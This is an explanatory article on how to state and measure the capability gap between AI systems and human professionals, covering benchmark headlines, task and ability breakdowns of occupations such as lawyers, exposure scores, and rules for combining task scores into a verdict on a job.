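# Specifying the capability gap between AI systems and human professionals

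## The parts of a claim that AI is far from replacing a professional

The capability gap between AI and a human professional is the difference between what an AI system and a person trained for the work can do, measured on a stated capability dimension. That dimension might be accuracy on a task, consistency across attempts, or the length of work the system completes without help. Economists, AI developers and journalists discuss the gap mostly because they want to know whether AI could take over jobs in law, accounting, programming or medicine. Many conclude that AI is still far from doing so, often without saying what they compared with whom.

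In a July 2026 headline, The College Fix described AI as "far from human level" and reported that "AI models score below 25% on job tasks". The figure comes from *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), which describes a test of AI agents (models that work through a task in steps with software tools). One reader could conclude that AI can do less than a quarter of professional work. Another could conclude that AI can do most of it but makes too many mistakes. A third might assume that professionals had taken the same test and done far better, although *Agents' Last Exam* reports no such trial. A worried accountant might conclude that accountants will keep their jobs. These readings conflict. If AI makes mistakes on work that it can do, a firm could let it try several times and pay one person to pick out the good results, and some accountants would lose their jobs.

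The researchers wrote that agents "can solve a meaningful fraction of professional tasks" and used the phrase "far from human-level performance" only for the hardest tasks in the test. The headline applied that phrase to the score for the whole test. Yiyou Sun, who led the study, told The College Fix that occupations dominated by routine procedures would probably be disrupted first, even while pass rates stay fairly low.

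Other outlets related the study directly to employment. Raphael Kahan (2026), in *Afraid of losing your job to AI?*, told readers of the Israeli news site ynet that the study would reassure them. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) presented it as a test of the prediction that AI agents will replace workers across most knowledge jobs within one to two years. Sun, quoted in the same article, described a prediction that agents will "surpass humans in almost all jobs", which is about performance rather than replacement. Snorkel AI, which contributed to the test and helped fund it, describes it in *Agents’ Last Exam* as a measure of task completion, not a forecast of the labour market.

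### What the claim has to state

A claim that AI is far from replacing a professional has eight parts. The table lists each part with an invented example from such a claim about tax accountants.

| Part | What the claim has to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks or skills | It names the pieces of work, or the abilities behind them, on which AI and people compete. | Preparing a small firm's annual tax return and answering the tax office's queries about it |
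| Aggregation rule | It gives the rule that turns results on several tasks into one verdict. | AI has to match the accountant on both tasks; excellent returns do not make up for poor answers |
| Test | It describes what the AI did to produce the evidence, and how someone scored it. | The AI prepares 300 past returns afresh, and a checker compares them with the correct versions |
| Human standard | It identifies the people who set the level to reach. | A typical accountant with five years' experience, rather than a trainee or the firm's best partner |
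| Quality and reliability | It sets how good the work must be, and how often. | No error that changes the tax due, in at least 99 returns out of 100 |
| Working conditions | It lists the time, tools, information and help available to each side. | The same client files and tax software, one working day, and nobody to correct the draft |
| Unit of distance | It names the quantity in which the gap is large or small. | Percentage points of error-free returns, or hours that an accountant spends on corrections |
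| Date and AI system | It says which system took the test, with which software around it, and when. | A named model with access to a spreadsheet program, in December 2026 |

Headlines are too short to state every part of the claim, and in conversation people can usually guess some of the parts, but two people may guess differently. An accountant who pictures a difficult audit and a software salesman who pictures a simple tax return can argue about whether AI is "far from" replacing accountants even if they agree on what AI systems have done.

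### Tasks, skills and occupations

Much of the later literature follows the definitions in the economist David Autor's *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* (2013), where a task is a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill is a worker's stock of capabilities for performing various tasks. Skills produce nothing until someone applies them to a task. A high mark in a tax-law exam is therefore evidence about a skill, but to produce a return that the tax office accepts, the accountant also needs to find the missing receipts and notice that the client has misunderstood a question.

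Economists describe an occupation as a bundle of tasks. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) adds that these tasks differ in their importance to the occupation and in how far AI can perform them. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) points out that two people with the same job title may spend their days on different mixes of tasks.

The choice between these units can change an estimate several times over. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) recounts the best-known case. Frey and Osborne asked experts to rate how readily computers could take over each of 702 US occupations as a whole, and found 47% of them at high risk. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn instead looked at the tasks within occupations, which vary a good deal even when the occupation's overall rating is high. They estimated the share at high risk at between 9% and 14% across the OECD,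 a group of mostly rich countries.

### Capability, adoption and replacement

Capability is what an AI system can do under stated conditions. Adoption is people's use of it in their work. Replacement means that AI does the whole job, so no employer pays a person to do it. An AI system can become more capable without people adopting it, and people can adopt it while it is still far from replacing them.

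Autor illustrates the step from capability to adoption with the carmaker Nissan, which used industrial robots heavily in Japan but much less in India. The robots were probably about equally capable and expensive in both countries. Indian workers cost much less, so Nissan gave them assembly work that robots did in Japan. Someone who looked only at the Indian factory might have concluded that robots were bad at assembling cars.

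Office work offers similar evidence. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) separates what AI could technically do for a task, whether tools that do it exist, whether people use them, and whether people routinely hand the work over to AI. It cites Massenkoff and McCrory's finding that people use language models for far fewer of an occupation's activities than capability estimates would suggest, even in occupations that rank high on those estimates.

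Economists use the term "exposure" for such estimates of how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up or do. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), a study of government work, states that exposure is "neither adoption nor an employment outcome", though readers often take the word as a warning of job loss.

Whether adopting AI for some tasks leads to replacing the professional depends on what happens to the job's other tasks. In another of Autor's examples, machines took over printing boarding passes and assigning seats from airport gate agents, while computers helped the agents find alternative flights and issue new tickets. The occupation survived with a different mix of work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) points out that automation may raise or lower wages depending on how much expertise the automated tasks require and what role they play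 in the occupation, so a count of automated tasks is a poor guide to what workers will earn.

### Benchmarks and jobs

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A job has no fixed set of tasks, involves colleagues and clients, and has consequences that may appear months later. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) describes the practical relevance of benchmark performance to real jobs as unclear. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give some reasons why performance on benchmarks and at work can differ: benchmarks often contain only work that is easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their systems specifically to do well on them.

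One way around this is to try AI on one's own work. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, did so for the group's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). In early 2026, Ho gave AI systems three tasks from the job: rebuilding an interactive web page for an economic model, writing an article from supplied data, and publishing an article on two websites. The systems failed all three, judged by whether Ho would want to use the result. Ho expected them to succeed within a few years but did not expect to be out of work then, because the job includes other tasks and Ho would spend the freed time on something else. If AI became better at preparing questions for a podcast, for instance, Epoch's staff would still have to ask good follow-up questions during the recording.

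### Three claims that need different evidence

Writers often present the claims "AI cannot do X", "AI does X worse than a professional" and "AI will not replace the people who do X" as though each supported the next. Each claim needs its own evidence, and any one of them can be true while another is false.

The claim that AI cannot do a task is hard to establish, because one clear success refutes it and failures only make it more likely. The arithmetic is simple. If a system has a probability p of succeeding at each independent attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, and for large n it comes to about 3/n. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this rule for 128 attempts without a success, which leave room for a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.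 A single failed attempt rules out almost nothing: by the same reasoning, the true rate could be as high as 95%. (The rule also works for errors, which is why the accountant's test in the table has 300 returns. If all 300 are free of serious errors, the error rate is probably no more than 1 in 100.)

Repeated attempts also help distinguish a system that cannot do a task from one that does it unreliably. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) separates accuracy, the chance of success on a single attempt, from whether the model can produce a correct answer at all. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A system that succeeds 5% of the time therefore has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. That is useful if a quick check can identify the correct answer, as it sometimes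 can in programming, but nearly worthless if checking each answer takes as long as doing the work.

An average score can hide how consistently a model completes each task. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. One model solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four. Another solves nine of the tasks on some attempts, but none of them on all four. Both could succeed in 24 of the 40 attempts, a pass rate of 60%. An employer could give the first model its six tasks without checking the results, but somebody would have to check everything the second one does.

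To show that AI does a task worse than a professional, researchers need results for both on the same tasks, scored by the same rule. Collecting these results is expensive, and researchers often don't have them. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), an early benchmark of office work, concluded from the agents' failures that there was "a big gap" before AI could do most human jobs on its own, but acknowledged a lack of resources to test human professionals on the tasks. The study behind the 2026 headline has a firmer basis because experts supplied projects they had already completed, which shows that at least one professional could do the work, typically in days or weeks. It doesn't show how many others would pass the same checks, or pass them within the five hours each AI agent had. Experts with their usual time would very likely beat a score below 25%, but nobody has measured by how much.

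Whether AI will replace the people who do a task depends on employers as well as on AI. In Autor's account, a task goes to whoever or whatever can do it at the lowest economic cost, and quality is only one element of that cost. A system that prepares worse tax returns than an accountant could still displace accountants if it were cheap enough and clients tolerated the errors. Accountants might also keep their jobs despite a better system if the law required their signature, or if lower prices brought in enough new clients. The relevant evidence concerns prices, rules, hiring and what firms do with the time they save, none of which a test of AI agents measures.

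### An order and a distance

A claim that an AI system is "worse than" a professional requires only a ranking. If graders repeatedly compare an AI system's report with an accountant's on the same question, without knowing who wrote which, and keep preferring the accountant's, then the accountant is better at writing such reports. Their choices do not show how much better, just as the finishing order of a race does not show how far ahead the winner was. "Far from" describes the size of the gap, so it requires a scale that measures distance. Statisticians call a scale that gives only order an ordinal scale, and one on which equal differences represent equal amounts an interval scale.

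The size of a gap measured in percentages depends heavily on the scoring rule, even though a percentage looks like an interval scale. Suppose a tax return has ten sections, and the accountant gets all ten right every time while the AI gets nine. If the examiner marks each section, the scores are 100% and 90%. If the examiner marks whole returns and accepts only perfect ones, they are 100% and 0%. The accountant is ahead under either rule, but the gap grows from 10 points to 100. Sun and colleagues report both the share of tasks that earned full marks and the average score with partial credit, and their agents score considerably higher on the second.

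An agent's score also depends on the mix of tasks. Sun and colleagues found that one agent had a higher pass rate on their full collection of tasks than on the part they had made public, because the full collection has a larger share of easier tasks. A score of 25% therefore does not mean that AI is a quarter of the way to matching a professional, and a rise from 25% to 50% may not take as much progress as a rise from 50% to 75%.

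Researchers have tried other units. One is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Ho's article used calendar time. The dates at which it gave AI even odds of managing each of the three tasks ranged from late 2027 to early 2029. Dates are easy to understand, but they are forecasts of when the gap will close, and two people who agree on what AI can do today may still give very different ones.

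Even with a good unit, someone has to decide how large a gap counts as far. If AI produces error-free returns 20 percentage points less often than an accountant does, that gap may be small enough for first drafts that the accountant will check anyway, but it is large for returns that go straight to the tax office.

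## Breaking a profession down into tasks, activities and skills

Any estimate of how far AI is from replacing lawyers starts with a description of what lawyers do. One common kind of description lists the tasks that make up the job, such as drafting a contract or questioning a witness. Another lists the abilities the job demands, such as reading comprehension, and how much of each it needs. Two people judging the same AI system can reach different verdicts if one works from tasks and the other from abilities.

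### Routine and non-routine tasks

Much of the economic research on tasks and automation builds on *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003). Economists already knew that workplaces with more computers tended to employ more university graduates, but they had not explained why. Autor and colleagues treated work as a series of tasks, such as moving an object, performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy, and asked which of these a computer could do.

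They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules, as in record-keeping, calculation or a bank teller's simpler transactions. They called it non-routine if nobody understood the rules well enough to put them into code. Driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque were non-routine, although most adults find them easy. Medical diagnosis, managing people and legal writing were also non-routine.

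The distinction mattered because they expected computers to replace people in routine tasks and to make people more productive in many of the others. A simple production function expresses this:

Q = (R + C)¹⁻ᵝ × Nᵝ

Q is output, R is routine labour, C is computer capital, N is non-routine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much non-routine work matters. Computers and routine workers appear inside the same bracket, so one can replace the other. Non-routine labour multiplies the result. If β is one half and the routine and non-routine inputs are both 4, output is 4. If cheap computers then raise the routine input to 16, output doubles to 8, and an extra hour of non-routine work adds twice as much as before. The economists' example from law was bibliographic search. Better searches improve legal research, which makes the lawyer who uses it more valuable.

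To test the idea, they used job ratings that US Department of Labor examiners had made after observing workplaces. Industries with a 10 percentage point higher share of routine work in 1960 ranked, on average, 19 percentile points higher in computer use in 1997. Between 1970 and 1998, employment also shifted from occupations heavy in routine office work to those heavy in non-routine analysis and communication. Both results were in the direction the theory predicted, but the routine share in 1960 explained only about a tenth of the differences in computer use between industries.

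Whether a task is "routine" in this sense depends on the technology of the time. In 2003 nearly all commercial software needed explicit instructions, and Autor and colleagues noted that pattern-recognising programs such as neural networks had so far played little part in the computer revolution. Language models learn from examples of text, so they can draft a legal brief without anyone first writing the rules for a good one. A task's place in the 2003 classification is therefore poor evidence of whether AI can do it today.

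Workers use the word "routine" differently, which makes it hard to measure routine work by asking them. Autor recalls a 2008 survey that asked people how much of their day they spent on short, repetitive tasks. Cleaners, food service workers and security guards reported about as much as clerks, and transport workers reported considerably more. Mopping a floor is repetitive for a janitor, but a robot has to recognise the furniture and steer around it.

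Acemoglu and Autor replaced the two fixed categories in 2011 with a range of tasks in order of complexity. In their model, which Autor summarises, low-, medium- and high-skilled workers and machines can all perform a task i, each with a productivity specific to that task. If α(i) is a machine's output on the task per hour and r is the cost of running it for an hour, then a unit of output costs r/α(i). An employer gives the task to the machine when that is less than a worker's wage divided by the worker's own output per hour. (The full model also has terms for technology that makes a whole group of workers, or all machines, more productive.)

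Because α depends on the task i, a machine can be twice as productive as a lawyer at searching case law but useless at calming an angry client. The model therefore has no single number for the machine's overall capability relative to the lawyer's, and anyone who wants one has to choose the tasks and decide how to combine the results.

### Lawyers in the US occupational database

Task lists for the United States usually come from O*NET, a Department of Labor database that covers about 1,000 occupations at several levels of detail. The entries for lawyers include the following:

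| Level | Example for lawyers | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Lawyers, who represent clients, draw up legal documents and advise on legal transactions | – |
| Task statements | 22 statements, including "Negotiate settlements of civil disputes" | Importance, relevance and frequency |
| Detailed work activities | 14 activities, including "Provide legal advice to clients" | None |
| General work activities | The same 41 activities for every occupation, including getting information | Importance and level |
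| Skills | Negotiation | Importance 4.0 out of 5, level 4.4 out of 7 |
| Abilities | Written comprehension | Importance 4.6 out of 5, level 5.0 out of 7 |

The 22 task statements vary widely in how much work they cover. One is "Supervise legal assistants." Another covers wills, deeds, patent applications, mortgages, leases and contracts, though lawyers who write patent applications seldom write wills. A third combines selecting jurors, arguing motions, meeting judges and questioning witnesses. Showing that AI can do 11 of the 22 tasks therefore doesn't show that it can do half of a lawyer's work.

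The database also classifies tasks as core or supplemental. A task is core if at least 67% of the workers surveyed say it is relevant to their job and they give it an average importance of at least 3 out of 5. The classification of lawyers' tasks has changed between versions. Presenting cases to judges and juries is supplemental in version 29.1, but it was not on the supplemental list in the copy of version 28 on VAView, a careers website that republishes the entries. Neither was selecting jurors or presenting evidence.

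The database describes an average over all lawyers, many of whom never appear in court, so the change does not mean that trials have become unimportant to trial lawyers. A claim about "lawyers" that relies on the core tasks may fit a company's contracts lawyer much better than a public defender. Autor regards this averaging as a basic limitation of task measures for whole occupations. The measures can also go out of date as jobs change.

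Work activities link occupations that share few task statements. Lawyers and purchasing agents both negotiate contracts, so a test of contract negotiation gives some evidence about both occupations. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, group the database's task statements into 18 such activities, including analysis and record-keeping, to describe what a benchmark represents. They warn that tasks that look alike can belong to different jobs. Someone who compiles a table of figures from several reports may be finishing an analysis or auditing somebody else's accounts, and an error that hardly matters in the analysis may be what the audit is meant to find.

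O*NET rates skills and abilities for importance from 1 to 5 and for level from 0 to 7, so, as *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* explains, a 3 on one scale means something different from a 3 on the other. The O*NET website converts both to a scale from 0 to 100. For lawyers, written comprehension scores (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) × 100 = 90 for importance and 5.0/7 × 100 = 71 for level. Negotiation scores 75 for importance and 63 for level.

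Importance and level measure different things. In Singulariki's *Written Comprehension*, a page that republishes the ratings, lawyers and molecular biologists have the same importance score of 4.6, but the biologists need a higher level, 5.5 against 5.0. Reading is important in 745 of the 894 rated occupations, so we can learn little about law in particular from a strong result on a reading test. Negotiation is more distinctive because it is important in only 257 of those occupations, according to Singulariki.

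The steps of the level scale are a questionable measure of difficulty, even for people. Autor cites a 2009 version of the scale for a skill called systems evaluation. Working out why a colleague did not finish a task on time was an example of level 2, understanding why a client is unhappy with a product was level 4, and evaluating the performance of a computer system was level 6. A National Research Council report doubted that any clear measure would rank evaluating the computer system above or below understanding the client. The order might well be reversed for software.

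In October 2024, the Department of Labor revised the values attached to such examples. O*NET's *Level Scale Anchors* provides them for abilities, knowledge, skills and work activities, but tasks have no level scale. The database therefore has the same entry for drafting a simple will and for drafting the will of someone who owns companies in three countries, although an AI system might manage the first and fail badly at the second.

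### How researchers turn task statements into exposure scores

The best-known exposure scores for language models come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They assessed whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for each task listed under US occupations, without lowering the quality. Each task got one of three main labels: not exposed, exposed with the model alone, or exposed only if someone built further software around the model. Human annotators who knew the models well assigned the labels, and GPT-4 did so separately.

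An occupation's score is a weighted share of its tasks. In the middle version of the measure, a task exposed with the model alone counts as 1, and a task that needs further software counts as one half. In an invented example, 8 of the 22 tasks for lawyers are exposed with the model alone, 9 need further software, and 5 are not exposed. The score is (8 + 4.5)/22, or 57%. Counting only the first group would give 36%, and counting both groups in full would give 77%.

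The 2023 paper estimated that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% in occupations with at least half. The 2024 version in *Science* showed more clearly how much exposure depends on software. Language models with simple interfaces could affect more than half the tasks in only 1.8% of jobs, but this rose to just over 46% when the researchers included additional software that already existed or that they thought likely. A newspaper could report either figure as the share of jobs highly exposed to AI.

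These figures are based on annotators' judgments of how much time a person would save with AI's help, so they don't measure the gap between AI and a professional. AI might halve the time a lawyer spends on a contract without being able to write the contract alone. The 50% cut-off also treats a time saving of 45% the same as no saving, and a task that AI does entirely by itself the same as one on which it saves half the time. The annotators knew a good deal about language models but had not worked in most of the occupations, so some of their labels were guesses about what the work involves.

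Exposure is also a weak guide to what people do with AI. Lee (2026) points out in *Position* that firms may reorganise whole sequences of tasks in ways that exposure scores do not capture. A law firm might keep every task on the list but have one lawyer check the drafts that three used to write. The low use that Massenkoff and McCrory found doesn't show that the original labels were wrong about capability, since people may have had other reasons not to use the models.

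Exposure scores are still useful for choosing which occupations to study. If nearly all of one occupation's tasks involve text and almost none of another's do, a language model will probably affect the first sooner. The scores are much less useful for ranking two occupations that both consist mostly of office work.

### Describing jobs by the abilities they demand

Felten, Raj and Seamans published a well-known measure of exposure that starts from abilities instead of tasks. They asked people how closely each of several AI applications, such as image recognition and language modelling, was related to each of 52 human abilities in the occupational database. They then averaged these ratings for every occupation, weighting each ability by its importance multiplied by its level:

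exposure = Σ(A × I × L) / Σ(I × L)

Here A is the link between AI and an ability, I is the ability's importance to the occupation, and L is its level. For lawyers, written comprehension has a weight of 4.6 × 5.0 = 23. In a 2023 version for language models, Felten and colleagues found that legal services were among the most exposed industries, as one would expect since lawyers spend their days reading and writing. But A measures how relevant AI is to reading, not how well AI reads, so the score would be the same if AI read contracts badly. The formula also treats levels as quantities that can be multiplied, which is hard to justify when it is unclear whether evaluating a computer is harder than understanding a client.

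The OECD's AI Capability Indicators (2025) rate how well AI performs on nine scales: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge and memory; vision; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. Experts defined five levels for each scale, with the fifth corresponding roughly to the full range of human ability. The OECD placed the AI systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale. Those ratings are now two years old, so they are more useful as a record of that time than as a description of current systems.

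Such indicators can show which broad kinds of work are likely to remain difficult. If a job requires social interaction at level 4 and AI is at level 2, improving the AI's writing will not be enough. But the indicators are too coarse to predict success on a particular task, since summarising a judgment and drafting a merger agreement may need the same level of language ability. It is also unclear which level a lawyer needs. The occupational database rates negotiation at 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 7, but that score can't be converted to the OECD's scale of 1 to 5 because the levels describe different things.

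In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) go into much finer detail, using 18 scales to rate how much of each ability or kind of knowledge an individual test question demands. A question about an obscure tax rule might need a lot of specialist knowledge and little reasoning, while a logic puzzle would need the opposite. They rated some 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks and tested 15 language models on them. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time.

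The resulting profiles help to predict whether a model will correctly answer a question it hasn't seen before. They predicted this better than methods that used only the question's text, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of task. This is an advantage over an average score, because two models with the same average may fail on different questions. But the evidence comes mostly from short questions with known answers. It would take a separate study to show that the same profiles predict who gets the better settlement in a negotiation, where the demands depend on what the other side does.

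People who do well on one task tend to do well on others, so psychologists can learn a lot about a person by measuring a few abilities. A lawyer who can explain a complicated lease can almost certainly read a simple one. AI systems are less predictable. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) tested 15 language models, without web access, on multiple-choice questions about written professional knowledge from 116 occupations. GPT-5.4 answered 60% correctly overall. It got every question for financial managers right and every question for actuaries wrong, although the two jobs call for many of the same abilities.

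The result for actuaries is weak evidence. The test has 480 questions, or about four per occupation, and a model that answers half the questions correctly will miss all four for an occupation about one time in sixteen. With 116 occupations, a few such failures are likely by chance. The differences between broad groups of occupations are more reliable. Leading models scored around 78–80% on questions for healthcare practitioners and 36–43% on those for office and administrative support, so an average over all occupations would have predicted either group's score poorly.

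Krishnan and colleagues also found that their ranking of models agreed closely (rank correlation 0.90) with the ranking from GDPval, a test in which experts judge AI-produced work. So a test of general knowledge can be a good guide to which model is better at professional work without showing which profession it is good at, or whether it is as good as a professional.

The best way to compare AI with a lawyer on a known task, such as reviewing leases, is to test that task directly. Ability profiles are more useful for guessing how AI would perform on untested tasks.

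### What task lists leave out

Critics of the task approach argue that a list of tasks cannot capture the most important parts of professional work. An experienced lawyer may sense that a witness is hiding something, know which colleague to consult, or realise that a client who wants to sue would do better to apologise. The argument about tacit knowledge goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, whom Autor and colleagues quote: "We can know more than we can tell." The critics argue that if lawyers can't say how they do these things, nobody can put them on a list.

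The official O*NET task list for lawyers includes more coordination and decision-making than one might expect, such as conferring with colleagues in other specialties, supervising legal assistants, developing strategies for a case and determining whether a lawsuit is advisable. Researchers often omit this work later, when they build tests from the tasks that are easiest to set and mark. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* found, for example, that interpersonal work was largely missing from benchmarks for AI agents.

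A list also doesn't have to explain how people do a task. A driving examiner can tell whether someone drives safely without a theory of how they judge distances, and a law firm can compare the settlements that two negotiators reach without asking either to explain their instincts. A machine doesn't have to work the way a person does, either. In 2003 Autor and colleagues gave the example of cash machines, which had taken over much of a bank teller's work although they could not verify a signature or make polite conversation.

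When software needed explicit rules, there was good reason to expect it to struggle with tasks that require tacit knowledge. That reason is weaker now that AI systems learn from examples, and they can also struggle with explicit knowledge. One question in *ORQA* asks for the concentration of anaesthetic gas that US workplace safety guidance allows during an operation on a large animal. The guidance states the limit explicitly, as 2 parts per million over an hour, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a different one. A human assistant could have looked it up in a minute, and the models probably could have too if they had been allowed to search the web.

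Some tacit knowledge depends on the particular workplace, which makes it harder to test. Hua and colleagues observe that much of what people use in knowledge work is in documents, systems and colleagues' heads, and differs from one workplace to the next. Assessing a grant application from a prepared file differs from finding the evidence in a whole archive, because whoever prepared the file has already decided what matters. A task statement for lawyers omits whether the relevant contracts are in one folder or whether only a retired partner remembers that they exist.

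The critics have a stronger case against separating the tasks at all. Autor gives the example of a technical support worker who can only read from a screen. The computer looks up known problems and the worker makes polite conversation, but the customer gets worse service than from someone who understands both the software and the complaint. Autor conjectures that many jobs will continue to combine technical and personal tasks because splitting them would lower quality.

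Lawyers' tasks can also depend on one another. Interviewing a client and negotiating a settlement are listed separately, but during the interview a lawyer may learn that the client cares more about ending the dispute quickly than about the money. If an AI system conducts the interview and leaves this out of its summary of the facts, the lawyer may negotiate for the wrong thing. Separate tests of the two tasks could still produce high scores. To measure how much is lost between the tasks, researchers would have to give AI systems and lawyers the same cases from the first interview to the settlement and compare the results.

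## Combining results on separate tasks into a verdict on the job

Until someone tests AI on whole cases, a verdict on the job has to come from scores on separate tasks. Suppose the work of a small law office consists of research, drafting, client interviews and negotiation. System A scores 0.9 on research, drafting and interviews but only 0.3 on negotiation. System B scores 0.7 on all four. Which system is closer to replacing the lawyer depends on the aggregation rule, which turns the task scores into one verdict.

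### Average, minimum and product

In the formulas below, s₁ to sₙ are a system's scores on n tasks, and w₁ to wₙ are weights that add up to 1. The office gives its four tasks equal weight.

| Rule | Formula | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | the smallest of s₁, …, sₙ | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Product | s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ | 0.22 | 0.24 |

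System A leads on the average, and system B leads on the minimum and the product.

With an average, good drafting can make up for bad negotiation. Averaging makes sense if the office wants to know how much work it could save, because an hour saved on drafting is worth about as much as an hour saved on anything else. The weights could be the hours each task takes, or importance ratings such as O*NET's, and the choice can change the result. If negotiation has weight w and the other tasks share the rest, A's average is 0.9 − 0.6w, so A loses its lead once negotiation counts for more than a third of the weight.

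Taking the minimum gives a system the score of its weakest task. This suits a claim about replacing lawyers, since an office without them would still have to negotiate, however good its drafts were. But a system that scored 0.3 on every task would tie with A, although A would be far more useful to a working lawyer.

Multiplying the scores suits work in which a single failure spoils the result. If the scores are chances of success and failures are independent, A gets all four tasks right in 22% of cases and B in 24%. Longer sequences are more likely to fail. Ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time all succeed only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). For all ten to succeed 95% of the time, each step would need a success rate of about 99.5%.

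Failures may well coincide. For example, a client who gives confused answers can cause trouble in the interview, the draft and the negotiation. The ten-step sequence would succeed 95% of the time if all the failures fell in the same cases, but only half the time if no two failures fell in the same case. Testing the ten steps separately cannot show how much the failures overlap.

Another simple rule is to count the tasks on which a system reaches a pass mark. With a pass mark of 0.8, A passes three tasks and B passes none. With a pass mark of 0.6, B passes all four and A still passes three.

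### Kremer's O-ring model

The product rule is best known in economics from the work of Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, on production in which one mistake can greatly reduce the value of the whole. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because its O-rings malfunctioned at the temperature on launch day. Leaving out capital equipment, the formula is:

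expected output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × n × B

Here n is the number of tasks, each done by one worker, and B is the output per worker when everyone works perfectly. A worker's q is the average share of the product's maximum value that remains after that worker does the task. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who ruins one product in twenty, or someone who always lowers its value by 5%. Kremer treats the two alike because the firms in the model care only about expected output. A client might care about the difference, since a lawyer who misses one filing deadline in twenty is more dangerous than one whose briefs are always slightly too long.

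In this model, improving on one task raises the product more when scores on the other tasks are high. Raising A's negotiation score from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.073 to its product, while raising its drafting score from 0.9 to 1.0 adds only 0.024. Either change adds 0.025 to the average. Even perfect scores on research, drafting and interviews would leave A's product at 0.3.

Kremer also assumes that a firm cannot replace quality with quantity. For example, two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good chef. This assumption holds less well for AI if attempts are cheap and someone can recognise a good result. Suppose a reliable checker looks at each of the ten steps and has the AI repeat any that failed. The sequence then always reaches the end, after about 10.5 attempts on average (10/0.95). But the employer has to pay for a check on every attempt, and these checks may cost more than the AI.

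### Comparisons on several dimensions

Philosophers have studied the same problem with ordinary words such as "healthier". If one person has healthier joints and another has a healthier heart, it is unclear which is healthier overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, treat each dimension as a voter who ranks the candidates. This lets them use results from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective ranking. The same approach applies to "better lawyer" if each task counts as a voter.

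The best-known of these results is a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. It concerns the case in which each task gives only an order of the candidates, and nobody can compare a lead on one task with a lead on another. Arrow set out conditions that a reasonable rule should meet:

- It ranks all the candidates, and if X is at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
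- It works for every possible set of task results.
- A candidate who is ahead on every task is ahead overall.
- The overall order of two candidates depends only on their own results, not on a third candidate's.
- No single task always decides the order, whatever the results on the others.

No rule meets all of these conditions when there are three or more candidates, as in a comparison between two AI systems and one professional.

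If "better lawyer" had to satisfy every condition, people could say that someone was better at drafting or at negotiation, but never that someone was better overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find this implausible, because people use such words without much trouble, so they consider which condition to give up. They regard the condition that someone ahead on every task is better overall as almost incontestable. Letting one task always decide seems wrong for most words. Excluding unrealistic combinations of results doesn't help much, since mathematicians have proved similar theorems for narrower sets of cases.

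If we give up the consistent ranking, we can use majority rule, under which the candidate who is ahead on more tasks wins. A then beats B by three tasks to one. With three candidates, however, the results can form a cycle. Suppose the order from best to worst is X, Y, Z for drafting; Y, Z, X for research; and Z, X, Y for negotiation. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each on two tasks out of three.

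Another option is to call one candidate at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on every task, which leaves some pairs unranked. A and B would then be unranked, as would a lawyer and an AI system that drafts better but negotiates worse. D'Ambrosio and Hedden doubt that ordinary comparisons leave so many pairs unranked.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden find it most natural to drop the condition that only the candidates' order on each task counts. If people can compare the sizes of leads on different tasks, a weighted sum meets all the other conditions. If scores have a true zero and are never negative, people can instead multiply them, raising each to a power that reflects how much the task matters. In either case the remaining conditions don't fix the weights, so a great many rules are admissible. They conclude that such comparisons are often vague, and that one candidate is definitely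 better only if every admissible rule puts that candidate ahead.

The context can still exclude some rules. An office that needs all four tasks done in every case has reason to reject the average, while an office that only wants help with its paperwork has reason to reject the minimum. Someone who claims that AI is far from replacing lawyers can therefore defend a rule by explaining the purpose of the comparison, but not by citing the scores.

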